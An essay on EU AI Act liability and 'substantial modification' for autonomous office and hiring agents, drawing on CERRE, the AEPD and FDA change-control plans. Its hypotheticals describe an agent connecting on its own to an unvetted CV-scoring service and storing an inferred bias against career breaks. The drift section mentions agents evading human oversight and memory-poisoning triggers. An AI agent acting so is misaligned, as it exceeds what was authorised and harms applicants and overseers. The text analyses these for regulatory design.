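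Premise 2 is false if the vendor advertised an agent that can run a whole office and did not exclude staff management. Even if the vendor did exclude it, the premise is open to challenge, because exclusions normally restrict what customers do, and this customer did nothing that the exclusion forbids. If the technical documentation describes an agent that is free to choose any method, one can argue that the vendor has not *consistently* excluded anything.

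Premise 3 seems right. Article 25(1) applies to distributors, importers, deployers and other third parties, and an agent is none of these. But the article does not expressly require the change to be deliberate, so a company could perhaps modify a purpose without realising it.

The main disagreement is likely to be over premise 4. On a narrow view, the manager set an ordinary goal and did not choose a method. On a broader view, a company that gives an agent a goal, access to employees' records and the power to assign work has accepted the obvious ways of reaching that goal, just as it would have if it had given the job to a team leader.

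The broader view is more plausible when the method is easy to predict. Giving urgent cases to the fastest employees is an obvious way to clear a backlog. If the agent had bought the employees' credit records to predict who would agree to work late, it would be much harder to say that the company had chosen that method.

Schnurr's CERRE paper says Article 25(1)(c) fits such systems poorly because there is no "deliberate deployment choice." The paper does not say whether responsibility should fall on the agent's provider or on the operator in whose environment the agent acts.

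### Provider, deployer or nobody

The case for holding the agent's provider responsible is that the provider designed how the agent chooses methods and is best placed to test and restrict it. Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider's basic compliance task is to exhaustively inventory the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. That inventory should show that the agent can read staff records and assign work, which makes this use foreseeable. The European Commission already takes a similar approach to the Act's bans. It says complying with the ban on harmful manipulation may require safeguards in an agent's design, so a clause in the terms of service may not be enough there either.

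But the vendor does not know what goals its customers will set or which records they will connect. Suppose it excluded staff management in all its materials and blocked every method it could foresee. If it were still responsible when an agent found another way, no exclusion would protect any vendor. All general agents would in effect be high-risk, contrary to the premise of Article 25(1)(c).

The employer, as deployer, set the goal, connected the records and benefited from the result. It can also look at how the agent distributed the work. The main problem with making it the provider is that a provider has to complete the conformity assessment before the system's first use, while the employer learns what the agent did only afterwards, if at all.

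One solution would be to treat the first occasion as misuse and make the employer the provider only if it lets the practice continue after it knew, or should have known, about it. The Act contains no such rule, but the rule would fit the idea of purpose, because by then the employer has chosen the use. It would also help with a case that CERRE wants guidance to cover, where employees gradually start using a system for high-risk work without their company deciding to. But the high-risk rules would not protect the twelve employees in the first week.

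The last option is to treat nobody as the provider until official guidance settles the matter. This is closest to the literal text, and it spares companies from penalties under a rule whose application they could not predict. The European Commission's planned guidelines on Article 25 will explain when third parties take on a provider's duties, but they cannot make anyone a provider if the article itself does not. Waiting also gives companies a reason to set vaguer goals and give their agents more freedom, since both make it easier to argue that nobody chose the regulated task.

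The most reasonable reading is probably that the vendor is responsible if it relied only on written restrictions to keep the agent from a foreseeable regulated task, and that the deployer becomes responsible once it knowingly lets the practice continue. This leaves a gap in responsibility when the agent uses methods that neither could have expected.

### The same case under data protection law

The question is easier to answer under EU data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places its main duties on the controller, the organisation that determines the purposes and essential means of processing personal data. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, published in February 2026 by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), explains how organisations should manage the distinctive features that agents bring to data processing.

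According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, the AEPD treats an agent as a technical means of processing data, not as a legal actor. Even when the agent acts autonomously, the law attributes its operations to the organisation that deploys it and determines its purposes and essential means. Under this approach, the employer is responsible for the agent's analysis of response times even though no one asked for it.

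The GDPR allows this answer because its duties attach to the processing of data, not to the first supply of a product. The employer was already the controller of its staff records before it licensed the agent, so there is no need to identify when someone took on a new role. However, Osborne Clarke's *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026) argues that adding an agent to a process will often change the data processing enough to require the employer to reassess its compliance. Introducing the agent triggers that reassessment, so the employer would not have to repeat it at every tool call.

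The comparison supports the broader view of premise 4, since an organisation that leaves the choice of method to software is still pursuing its own purpose. It also supports holding the employer responsible for how it uses the agent, but gives weaker support for making the employer a *provider* under the AI Act. A controller can tell employees what it does with their data, restrict the agent's access or switch it off. A provider must also document the system's design and show that it is accurate and robust. An employer may be unable to do this without the vendor's help, and under Article 25(2) the vendor may be entitled to refuse.

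### Filling the vacancy

The hiring example is easier than the complaints backlog because a person chose the regulated area. The manager asked the agent to fill a vacancy that had 200 applicants, and ranking them was an obvious way to decide whom to interview. Who becomes the provider depends mainly on how the vendor presented the office agent.

If the vendor offered the agent for all kinds of office work without consistently excluding recruitment, the agent would be high-risk from first supply under the draft guidelines. The vendor is the provider and the employer is a deployer. The vendor should have assessed the agent for use in hiring before selling it, and its failure to do so does not change the classification.

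If the vendor did consistently exclude recruitment, the employer probably becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(c), because the manager acts on its behalf. The change of purpose then happens when the manager makes the request, before the agent opens the calendar in step (a). The employer could reply that one request by one manager is misuse rather than a change of purpose, especially if it had told staff not to use the agent for hiring. That argument has some force for a single vacancy, but almost none if the HR department fills every vacancy this way.

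The agent's four steps do not change the purpose in either version. The agent is selecting people for a job whether or not it finds a scoring service, starts subagents or saves a preference.

Under data protection law, the employer is the controller in both versions, however the vendor describes the product. Only step (b) complicates this, because the agent sends applicants' data to another company. A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026) reports that the roles of controller and processor need specific analysis when an agent acts autonomously. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. The scoring service may be a processor if it only scores the CVs for the employer, but if it keeps them to improve its own product, it is probably a controller too.

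## Substantial modification

The conformity assessment of a high-risk hiring agent covers the agent as it was before it was supplied. A later change requires a new assessment only if it is a substantial modification, and it is debatable how many of an agent's runtime actions can meet that test.

### What the definition requires

In the European Commission's text of Article 3(23), a substantial modification has four elements:

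- There is a change to an AI system.
- The change comes after the system's placing on the market or putting into service.
- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

The Act does not define "change". A new version of the software is clearly a change, but it is less clear whether an agent changes when it only saves a note or connects to another service. The timing is easier to establish, because everything an agent does for a customer happens after supply.

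The same change can be substantial for one product and not for another, because whether the provider foresaw it depends on that provider's own assessment. Suppose two hiring agents start to use the same tool for analysing video interviews. One provider tested the tool before supplying the agent and described it in the technical file, while the other never considered video. Only the second agent has undergone a change its provider did not foresee.

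The word "affected" is the hardest to interpret. The high-risk requirements include risk management, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. On a narrow reading, a change affects compliance only if the system no longer meets one of these requirements. On a wider reading, a change also affects compliance if the system might no longer meet one, so that someone has to check.

Recital 128 supports the wider reading. In the European Commission's text, it refers to a change that "may affect" compliance and gives as examples a new operating system and a new software architecture, neither of which makes a system unlawful by itself. The narrow reading would also let a provider skip the new assessment by deciding that the system still complies, which is what the assessment is meant to determine. But the wider reading, taken literally, would cover almost every update. CERRE suggests a test between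 the two, which asks whether a change has significantly affected the system's performance or properties such as bias and robustness.

A change of purpose is enough even if the software stays the same. In an example from CERRE, a retailer buys a system that its vendor assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The HR department then uses it to decide which employees to promote, feeds it their performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. CERRE thinks this is probably a substantial modification if the original assessment did not anticipate it. It is less sure about a retailer whose only change is to use the system for all its advertised jobs, because that is still recruitment.

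### What follows from a substantial modification

A substantially modified system counts as a new one, so Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment. The Digital Omnibus amended Article 43, but the rule on modifications appears unchanged, because the recital on that article in the final text (Council of the EU, 2026) describes changes to paragraph 3.

CERRE points out that, under the Blue Guide, a new assessment does not require repeating tests or rewriting documents for aspects that the modification does not affect. For example, if a vendor replaces the part of a hiring agent that reads CVs, earlier tests of the interview scheduler may still be good evidence.

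Under Article 25(1)(b), a customer or other third party that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider if the system remains high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes the Omnibus amendments, the original vendor then stops being the provider of "that specific AI system" but has to help the new provider. Under the amended text, this help includes adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation.

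The exception for vendors that forbid high-risk use presumably does not apply to a hiring agent, because the agent was high-risk from the start. An employer that substantially modifies a hiring agent may therefore be able to demand the vendor's documents. An employer that turns an office agent into a recruiting tool against its vendor's instructions also becomes a provider, but cannot demand them.

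### Older tests for software updates

The AI Act took the concept from general product law, and the Blue Guide has a test for software. As Nannini and colleagues summarise it, a software change turns a product into a new one if all of the following are true:

1. The change modifies the product's original functions, type or performance, and the initial risk assessment did not anticipate this.
2. The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
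3. Someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

Most updates are not substantial modifications. CMS's *2022 Blue Guide the updated EU product rules* explains that software updates and repairs generally count as maintenance.

Nannini and colleagues argue that the test suits firmware updates and patches but not agents, and they call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current rules. An agent's behaviour may shift gradually until it falls outside the range that the risk assessment covered, with no single event that anyone could call the modification. It is also unclear whether anyone has made the product available again if the same copy is still running for the same customer.

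The AI Act removes part of the tension. Article 43(4) applies whether or not anyone supplies the modified system again, so the third condition in the Blue Guide matters much less. The Act's definition also does not expressly require an increase in risk. The remaining problem is identifying the change. If an agent has saved 400 notes since January and its rankings are now noticeably different, perhaps no single note made a detectable difference.

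The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar definition, but its test for updates, given in Prighter's *Recital 39*, differs slightly from the Blue Guide's. Under the Act, either an unforeseen change or an increase in risk can make an update a substantial modification once the manufacturer makes the updated product available. But a security update that is meant to lower the risk and does not change the product's purpose is not a substantial modification.

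A similar exception would be attractive for AI, since it would be odd to discourage a vendor from fixing a fault. But it would be harder to apply, because an update to a ranking system can help some people and harm others. CERRE describes an HR department that regularly retrains its hiring system on the last twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift how well it performs for different demographic groups. If the ranking becomes more accurate on average but less accurate for applicants over 50, it is hard to say that the risk has simply gone down.

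The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announced cybersecurity guidance in July 2026 that covers substantial modification, among other subjects, and contains 67 practical examples. CERRE reports that an earlier draft assessed updates by whether they open new ways to attack the product or make a known risk more likely or more serious. CERRE thinks the AI Act could borrow this method but not the thresholds, because the AI Act also protects people from harms such as discrimination.

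### Planned adaptation, continued learning and drift

Nannini and colleagues divide the changes that can happen while an agent is running into three kinds.

*Anticipated adaptive behaviour* is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw it, tested it, described it in the technical documentation and assessed its risks. Examples include selecting a tool from a documented catalogue, responding to information given earlier in the same session, and looking up documents to use in an answer. None of these alters the model or the structure of the system.

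*Continuous learning* alters the system by updating the model's weights with data from the agent's use, for example by fine-tuning on users' corrections. Any resulting change in behaviour could be a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee and test this learning in the conformity assessment. The Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance.

*Emergent behavioural drift* is the hardest kind to classify. It occurs when an agent uses tools in ways the provider did not anticipate, accumulates memory across sessions that gradually changes its behaviour, combines tools to do things outside its documented uses, or finds ways around human oversight. An attacker can also cause drift by planting text in the agent's memory that affects its behaviour only under particular conditions, perhaps weeks later.

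The boundary between learning and drift is less clear when an agent's behaviour changes because of its saved notes. Nannini and colleagues describe learning mainly as a change to the model, which would exclude such notes. But recital 128 describes it as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which arguably includes an agent ranking applicants differently because of its notes. On that reading, the exemption for learning systems could cover memory too, provided that the vendor set limits on it in advance. This reading seems better, because applicants are affected in the same way wherever the agent stores what it has learned.

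### Tools, memory, models and prompts

Applied to a hiring agent with a valid assessment, these categories give fairly clear answers for some changes and not for others.

Using a *tool from a documented catalogue* is normally just use of the product, but being listed is not enough on its own. A vendor that documents 3,000 tools and has tried only 40 of them has foreseen the other 2,960 only in a weak sense. An agent can also put a familiar tool to a new use. If the vendor tested an email tool for sending invitations, and the agent uses it to search the company's old messages for remarks about an applicant, that use is closer to drift even though the tool is in the catalogue.

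A *newly discovered tool* changes the system in a way the vendor probably did not foresee, unless its assessment covered connections to unfamiliar services. Whether the change is substantial depends on what the tool does. A service that converts salaries into euros barely affects compliance if it works correctly, but one that scores CVs directly affects accuracy and bias. CERRE lists external tools among the changes that can alter a system's risks, and gives the example of a system that can suddenly use them and operate more autonomously.

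*Stored memory* also has to be judged by its content. A note that the manager prefers short summaries is harmless, but one recording a preference for applicants without career breaks could disadvantage parents in every later ranking. Each is a single line in the same file, and a log that records only "memory updated" would not distinguish them.

*Replacing the underlying model* is the most likely of these changes to be substantial. In one of CERRE's examples, the vendor of a hiring system replaces its general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly affects the accuracy of the system's predictions. CERRE does not consider this change automatically substantial, because the vendor may have anticipated the upgrade. Assessing a model that does not exist yet is difficult, but a vendor could at least specify in advance which tests any replacement must pass.

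The old and new versions may rank applicants quite differently, even if they are legally the same model because they come from one large training run. The vendor may therefore have to reassess the agent.

A *changed system prompt* can range from trivial to substantial. The system prompt is the standing instructions that the program sends to the model with each request. Correcting its spelling is trivial. Adding an instruction to judge applicants' leadership potential from their writing style gives the agent a new function, even though the code and the model stay the same. An employer that adds that instruction to a vendor's hiring agent may become the agent's provider.

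Employers can also change a system through settings that the vendor supplies. CERRE describes an HR department that uses such settings to adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. Even if the vendor expected customers to make these changes, it may not have tested every value the settings allow. A careful vendor would limit the range to the values it has tested.

Some modifications are not technical. CERRE's list includes changes to human oversight, which are easy to overlook. Suppose the vendor assessed its agent assuming that a recruiter reads every rejection before the agent sends it. If the employer removes this step to save time, the agent still produces the same rankings, but the system no longer has the oversight that the assessment described.

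### Agents whose drift nobody can trace

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot currently go on the EU market. They argue that the provider must show that the system meets the requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and cannot do so if the agent's behaviour may have left the assessed range without anyone being able to tell. Detecting such a change, they say, requires the provider to keep versions of the agent's runtime state, which includes its available tools, its memory and the rules that limit its actions.

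Keeping versions of an agent's memory helps a vendor distinguish the effects of changes in memory from chance, since language models often give different answers to the same input. Suppose that before supply, a vendor repeatedly ran its hiring agent on the same 200 test applications. The number of applicants over 50 in the top 20 varied between 6 and 10, with an average of 8. In June, a single run puts 6 of them in the top 20. This could be chance or the effect of notes the agent has saved since January. The vendor can investigate by running the test 50 times with each memory, but only if it has copies of both. An average of 8 with the January memory and 6 with the June memory would point to the notes as the cause.

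Saved versions are slightly less necessary than this argument implies, because a vendor could also detect a shift without them by running the test applications through the live agent every month and watching the average. This would not reveal the cause, though, and it would miss any shift that affected only kinds of applicant outside the test. Versions are most useful for explaining drift and reversing it.

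Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers take regular snapshots of the runtime state, continuously compare the agent's behaviour with the original assessment, set limits that automatically trigger a reassessment, and write down how they will decide whether a change is substantial. However, the snapshots may contain personal data from the agent's memory. The same paper reports that Spain's data protection authority wants strict limits on how long agents keep such data, and memory that allows erasure. A vendor may therefore have to delete some of the evidence it would need to explain a later change.

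It is less clear how many agents the conclusion covers. An agent with a fixed set of tools and no memory between sessions gives a provider little to trace. At the other extreme, Nannini and colleagues say that providers have no way yet to demonstrate conformity for drift in multi-agent systems, because nobody has published suitable evaluation methods. If that is right, even a vendor with perfect records could not lawfully sell a high-risk orchestrator that drifts with its subagents. This goes further than their recommendations suggest, because snapshots and monitoring would not be enough.

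The Act's rule on learning systems makes it hard to argue that an agent is unchanged when it saves notes as its designers intended. The rule exempts automatic adaptation from the test only if the provider determined it in advance, and the exemption would be unnecessary if such adaptation were never a change. The argument would not help the vendor much even if it were correct. If the agent in June is the same product as in January, the vendor should have assessed its June behaviour before supply.

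A broad initial assessment may be a better defence. In it, the vendor could state that the agent will connect to whatever services it needs and adapt to each customer, then argue that it foresaw everything. Article 3(23) partly supports this, because "foreseen or planned" is looser than the "pre-determined" that Article 43(4) requires for learning systems.

But the vendor has to foresee the change *in the conformity assessment*, which Article 3(20) defines as the process of demonstrating whether the system fulfils the requirements. Predicting that the agent might do anything does not demonstrate that it will remain accurate and fair whatever it does. CERRE likewise says that later changes must stay within the limits of the risk assessment. A vendor can therefore make its assessment very broad only if it tests the system just as broadly. Vendors assess hiring systems themselves, though, so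 a vendor that claims too much may go unchallenged until a market surveillance authority asks to see its assessment.

The conclusion is wrong about timing. Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that the essential requirements "are already binding" and described their conclusion as the current legal position, but the high-risk rules did not apply then. The rules will not apply to hiring until December 2027, and until then they do not stop anyone from selling a hiring agent that drifts. The transitional rule for older systems may also allow a private employer to keep using an agent that its vendor supplied before then, because an agent probably does not change its *design* by filling its memory.

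For high-risk agents supplied after that date, the argument is largely sound if the vendor cannot detect when the agent's behaviour has moved outside the assessed range. Vendors can avoid the problem fairly simply by switching off memory between sessions for hiring work and restricting the agent to tools they have tested. They would then know how the agent they sell behaves, though it would be less useful because the manager would have to repeat some instructions for every vacancy.

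### Criteria, lists and small changes

The European Commission has promised guidance on substantial modification but had apparently not published it by early December 2026. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk, and say that other guidelines will follow on the requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers.

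CERRE suggests that the guidance could start with general criteria based on whether a change adds functions that create new or greater risks, or significantly affects how the system performs. Where feasible, numerical thresholds could make these criteria more predictable. The guidance would also describe the levels at which changes occur, from the model and its tools to safeguards and human oversight, and list examples of changes that normally count as substantial and changes that do not. CERRE takes the use of examples from EU guidance on medical devices, which combines examples of significant and non-significant software changes with a flowchart. CERRE adds that engineers and product teams, as well as lawyers, should be able to use the guidance.

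The lists would help most with changes people make deliberately, such as replacing a model, and less with what an agent does by itself, because saving a note or connecting to a tool could belong on either list. For agents, the criteria about effects seem more useful, although someone has to measure those effects.

CERRE also warns against setting the threshold too low. Developers update AI systems constantly, and a vendor that has to repeat the assessment after every improvement may make fewer of them. CERRE therefore wants routine changes to generally stay outside the rule. A vendor could still transform a system through many small updates, none of them substantial by itself, so CERRE suggests a periodic review of whether such updates have together become a substantial modification. It acknowledges that the reviews would create extra work.

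Suppose each monthly update to a hiring system lowers the share of shortlisted applicants who have career breaks by half a percentage point. If the vendor compares each version only with the one before, it will never see a difference worth investigating. After two years, the share will have fallen by 12 points, which the vendor would notice if it compared the current version with the one it originally assessed.

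There is a good case that the Act already requires that comparison. The test in Article 3(23) is whether a change was part of the *initial* conformity assessment, not whether it differs much from last month's version. But the definition refers to "a change" in the singular, and a vendor could argue that none of its 24 changes meets the test. That reading would let the vendor avoid a new assessment by dividing an update into smaller pieces, so the Commission should explicitly reject it.

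An agent can save hundreds of notes in a week, so a yearly review might suit it less well than software that its developer updates monthly. Reviews would probably work better if they started when the agent's results had changed by a set amount or when it had added a certain number of tools or notes, whichever came first. A calendar date could remain as a fallback for changes the measurements miss.

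### The scoring service and the saved preference

Steps (b) and (d) of the hiring example are the most likely to be substantial modifications. We assume here that the vendor assessed its agent as a high-risk system for recruitment, so the changes can be compared with that assessment.

In step (b), the agent finds a CV-scoring service that its documentation doesn't cover and connects to it. If the agent uses the scores to rank the applicants, the service becomes part of how the system reaches its results. The purpose is still recruitment, but the change very likely affects compliance, because the vendor's evidence on accuracy and bias comes from tests without this service. The connection is therefore probably a substantial modification, unless the vendor's assessment covered scoring services of this kind and set conditions that this one meets.

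Who made the modification is less obvious, since the agent itself cannot be a provider. If the vendor sold the agent with the freedom to connect to new services, the change results from the vendor's design, and it seems right that the vendor remain the provider and have to reassess the agent. If the vendor had switched this freedom off for hiring and the employer switched it on, the employer has a much weaker claim that it changed nothing and would probably become the provider.

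The new assessment would come too late for these 200 applicants. The agent may disconnect from the service as soon as it has the scores, and it then matches the vendor's documentation again. Assessing the temporary version would make sense only if someone wanted to use it again. Otherwise, it is sensible to discard the scores and have the assessed version rank the applicants again. The vendor could prevent the problem by having the agent ask for approval before it uses an unfamiliar service for hiring, and by allowing approval only for services the vendor has already assessed.

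In step (d), the agent saves a preference that alters later rankings. Suppose the manager passes over two applicants with career breaks, and the agent notes that the company values continuous employment. If "learning" is read to include memory, the note can count as a change. Whether the change is substantial depends on what the vendor planned. If the vendor's assessment allowed the agent to remember only job requirements that the manager has expressly stated, the note falls outside the assessment. If the assessment covered preferences that the agent infers from the manager's decisions, and the vendor tested how such preferences affect different groups, the note may fall within it.

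A single note will often have too small an effect to count as a substantial modification. But if thirty similar notes accumulate over ten vacancies, the agent may be applying a hiring policy that nobody at the company adopted, and the case for one becomes much stronger.

The notes also differ from customer to customer, and the vendor may have sold the same version to 5,000 employers. Article 25(2) refers to "that specific AI system", which suggests that one employer's copy can become a new system while the others do not. The vendor would then have to compare 5,000 sets of notes with a single assessment, which is a good reason to limit what the agent can store about hiring.

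## Changes approved in advance

The AI Act lets a provider cover some later changes in its original assessment, but according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Act does not specify how much detail the provider must give. Regulators of medical devices and vehicles have addressed this in more detail, and the same article treats the US plans for medical AI as the most developed model outside the EU.

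### Change control plans for medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. If the manufacturer later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it generally has to apply again. This slows improvements to software that the manufacturer could retrain every few months.

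With a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a manufacturer can get permission for a set of future changes when it applies to sell a device. The FDA proposed such plans in 2019, and Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA issued its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024 and replaced it in August 2025 with a new version under the same title. In both versions, the plan has three parts, and the FDA reviews it together with the device.

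The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the reason for it. In the 2024 text, the manufacturer also has to state how often it expects to make changes, whether software will make them automatically, and whether all copies of the device will change in the same way or could differ, for example by adapting to one hospital's patients. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

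The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will carry out each change, including how it will handle data, retrain the model, test performance, and release the update to users. The manufacturer sets the pass mark in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data. It compares the changed device with both the original and the latest version. If a change fails its test for a reason related to the plan, the manufacturer records the failure and does not make the change.

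The *impact assessment* sets out the benefits and risks of each change, and how the protocol reduces the risks. It also has to consider how the changes affect one another, what they do in combination, and how they affect the rest of the device.

The FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers while a doctor examines a patient, with the help of a drug that makes the cancers easier to see. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to make detection faster, provided that sensitivity (the share of cancers the system finds) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly leaves unmarked) stay above set levels. If retraining makes the system 20% faster with equivalent accuracy, the manufacturer can release the update without applying again. But it has to apply if it wants to use the system with a different dose of the drug,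 because the plan does not mention that change and it could significantly affect safety.

At least one manufacturer has updated a product in this way. Its software, Fibresolve, helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on patients whose data was not used in retraining. Before release, the manufacturer also had to confirm that the update was no worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients.

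### What a plan may include

A plan is optional, and it should contain only changes that would otherwise need a new application. Companies still propose plans for changes that do not need one, an FDA official complained, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs. The FDA considers three kinds of change generally suitable:

- better measured performance, usually through retraining on new data of the same kind;
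- new sources of input or compatible equipment, such as another make of scanner;
- use for a particular group within the patient population that the device already serves.

The device must keep its intended use, and in general the plan should not extend that use to new medical conditions or patients. The FDA will consider automatic changes, but it decides case by case and suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" for them. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* describes a plan as "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

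If a change is not in the plan, the manufacturer has to work out under the ordinary rules whether it needs a new application. If the change is in the plan but the manufacturer did not follow the protocol, it very probably needs one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) confirms that the current version also covers when a change still requires an application. Under the 2024 text, departing from a plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can then seek to seize it or obtain an injunction. Changing the plan itself normally requires FDA authorisation too.

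The FDA also limits how far planned changes can lower the standard for later products. Many manufacturers get a device authorised by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device had a plan for changes, they must compare the new device with the version from before those changes, unless the FDA has since cleared the changed version in a new application.

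Few manufacturers use these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues' *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), as reported in Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026), found that 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a plan, or 5.4%. The FDA had no final guidance for the first 23 months of that period, which may explain part of the low use. The researchers suspect barriers that nobody has identified yet.

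They also found that public information was complete for only 72% of the plans. For the rest, it left out at least one of four elements: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment or how the manufacturer would notify users. The FDA may have seen the missing elements, but a hospital that relies on the public information cannot check an update against them.

### Significant changes under EU medical-device guidance

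The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the EU member states, publishes general guidance instead of approving individual plans. Its *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (2023) sorts common changes into significant and non-significant ones, so that a manufacturer can predict the consequences of an update.

The guidance covers only devices that manufacturers still sell under certificates that predate the current EU regulation. These devices can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class, if their design and intended purpose do not change significantly. Manufacturers can sell a significantly changed device only under the current regulation.

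Fixing a bug so that software works as originally specified is not a significant change, provided the fix does not worsen the balance of risks and benefits. Replacing a required user input with a closed-loop algorithm is a significant change. For example, an update would be significant if it let an insulin pump set doses by itself when the patient previously had to confirm each one.

A manufacturer that concludes a change is not significant must document its justification and show it to an authority on request. If a notified body issued the certificate, that body also verifies the changes.

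### Software versions in approved vehicles

Vehicle regulators approve a type of vehicle, and its manufacturer may then send new software to thousands of cars of that type. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) therefore makes approval depend on both the vehicle and the manufacturer's process for managing updates.

An authority has to certify this process, called a software update management system. For every update, the manufacturer records the purpose, the vehicle functions it may affect, whether it affects an approval, and confirmation that it passed its tests. To decide whether an update affects an approval, the manufacturer checks, among other things, whether the earlier test results still cover the vehicle. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer may need an extension. Otherwise, the existing approval remains valid.

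The regulation also provides for an identifier, the RXSWIN, for the software that matters to a particular approval. UL, a testing company, gives steering software as an example. An inspector can read the identifier from the car and check whether that software is approved. A manufacturer that does not store identifiers on its vehicles must declare the software versions to the authority.

### Limits instead of a list of changes

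An FDA plan works because the manufacturer can name each change before making it. An agent combines tools, models and subagents during use, and nobody can list every combination in advance. With a catalogue of 40 tools, an agent can choose 9,880 different sets of three and make more than 100 million different sequences of five calls. These figures exclude the different inputs it could send to each tool.

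The FDA's suggestion for automatic changes fits agents better because it sets a range within which the software can change, without requiring a list of every result. A plan for an agent could likewise consist mainly of limits on what the agent can do, and a short list of changes the vendor expects to make, such as adding a tool.

Testing the ends of a range sometimes provides evidence about the middle. MDCG does not consider it a significant change when a manufacturer adds a stent (a tube that holds a blood vessel open) whose length lies between two certified lengths. A vendor that has tested its agent with one subagent and with three has some evidence about how it will behave with two. But this reasoning does not work for tools, because no tool lies between a calendar and a CV-scoring service. The vendor has to test each tool and keep the catalogue short enough to test all the tools together.

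Two weaknesses would remain. The FDA reviews a plan before the device goes on sale, whereas the vendor of a hiring agent in the EU would assess its own plan. The FDA's impact assessment concerns the manufacturer's own device, so it would not necessarily prevent the problem in CERRE's hospital example, where one vendor's planned update disrupts another vendor's system.

### A plan for a hiring agent

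The vendor of a purpose-built hiring agent might set limits like these:

| Part of the plan | Limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tool catalogue | Six tools, each in a fixed version and covered by an agreement with its supplier | The program blocks any other tool |
| Permissions | The agent reads only the files for the current vacancy, drafts rejections without sending them, and saves only requirements that the manager has stated | The program blocks the action and alerts a recruiter |
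| Subagents | No more than three per task, running on either of two named models, and none can start subagents of its own | The orchestrator does the remaining work itself |
| Behaviour | In 50 runs on the same 200 test applications, an average of seven to nine applicants over 50 reach the top 20 | The vendor suspends ranking and reassesses the agent |

The program around the model has to enforce the limits on tools, permissions and subagents, because the model might not follow instructions in the system prompt. The catalogue also offers little protection if one of the six tools can run code with internet access, since the agent could use that tool to reach any other service.

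The plan needs to limit both how many subagents each agent can start and how many levels of subagents can exist below the orchestrator (the depth). If every agent can start three others, one level allows at most four agents, including the orchestrator. Two levels allow 13, and five allow 364. A vendor that limits only how many subagents each agent can start therefore hasn't limited the size of the system.

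The behavioural limit, by contrast, shows the vendor when the agent's results have moved too far from those in the original assessment, but it cannot stop a single bad ranking. Single runs vary a good deal, but chance alone would rarely move the average over 50 runs by a whole applicant from the eight in the earlier example.

A second behavioural limit could apply to the share of tasks in which the agent uses its tools in an order that never occurred during testing. If that share rose from 2% in January to 15% in June, the vendor would have reason to run new tests even if the rankings looked normal.

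The vendor could also adapt an idea from the vehicle rules and give each combination of model version, system prompt, tool catalogue and limits its own identifier, which the program could log with every ranking. If an applicant complained months later, the employer could check whether an assessed version had produced the ranking. The log would also need to include a copy of the agent's saved notes.

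Such an identifier is reliable only if the vendor controls the parts it describes. A car manufacturer decides when to update the steering software, but an agent's vendor may depend on a model that another company updates without warning. That vendor would have to use a fixed version of the model or repeat its tests whenever the model changed.

### What the vendor could test before release

Permissions are the easiest part to test, because ordinary software enforces them. The vendor can attempt every forbidden action and check that the software blocks it, whatever the model produces. These tests do not show how the agent will use the information it can access. For example, an agent allowed to read a CV can still infer an applicant's age from the year of a degree.

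The vendor can also test a short catalogue fairly thoroughly. Six tools form 63 sets, counting single tools, and the vendor could run the 200 test applications with each set. Forty tools form about 1.1 trillion sets, too many to test this way. Even with six tools, the vendor can only sample the orders in which the agent might use them and the inputs it might send. The FDA notes that more comprehensive testing can support a broader plan, and by the same principle a vendor could add tools as its evidence grew.

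The limits on subagents leave few arrangements to test. If order does not matter, there are ten ways to run up to three subagents on two models, counting the option of using none. For each arrangement, the vendor should check the merged ranking as well as the separate rankings.

The vendor cannot know before release whether the agent will stay within its behavioural limits, because that depends partly on what customers ask it to do. But the vendor can test whether its measurements would detect a problem. For example, it could fill the agent's memory with thirty notes favouring continuous employment and repeat the test runs. If the top 20 then included about as many applicants over 50 as before but none with career breaks, the vendor would know it needed to measure career breaks too.

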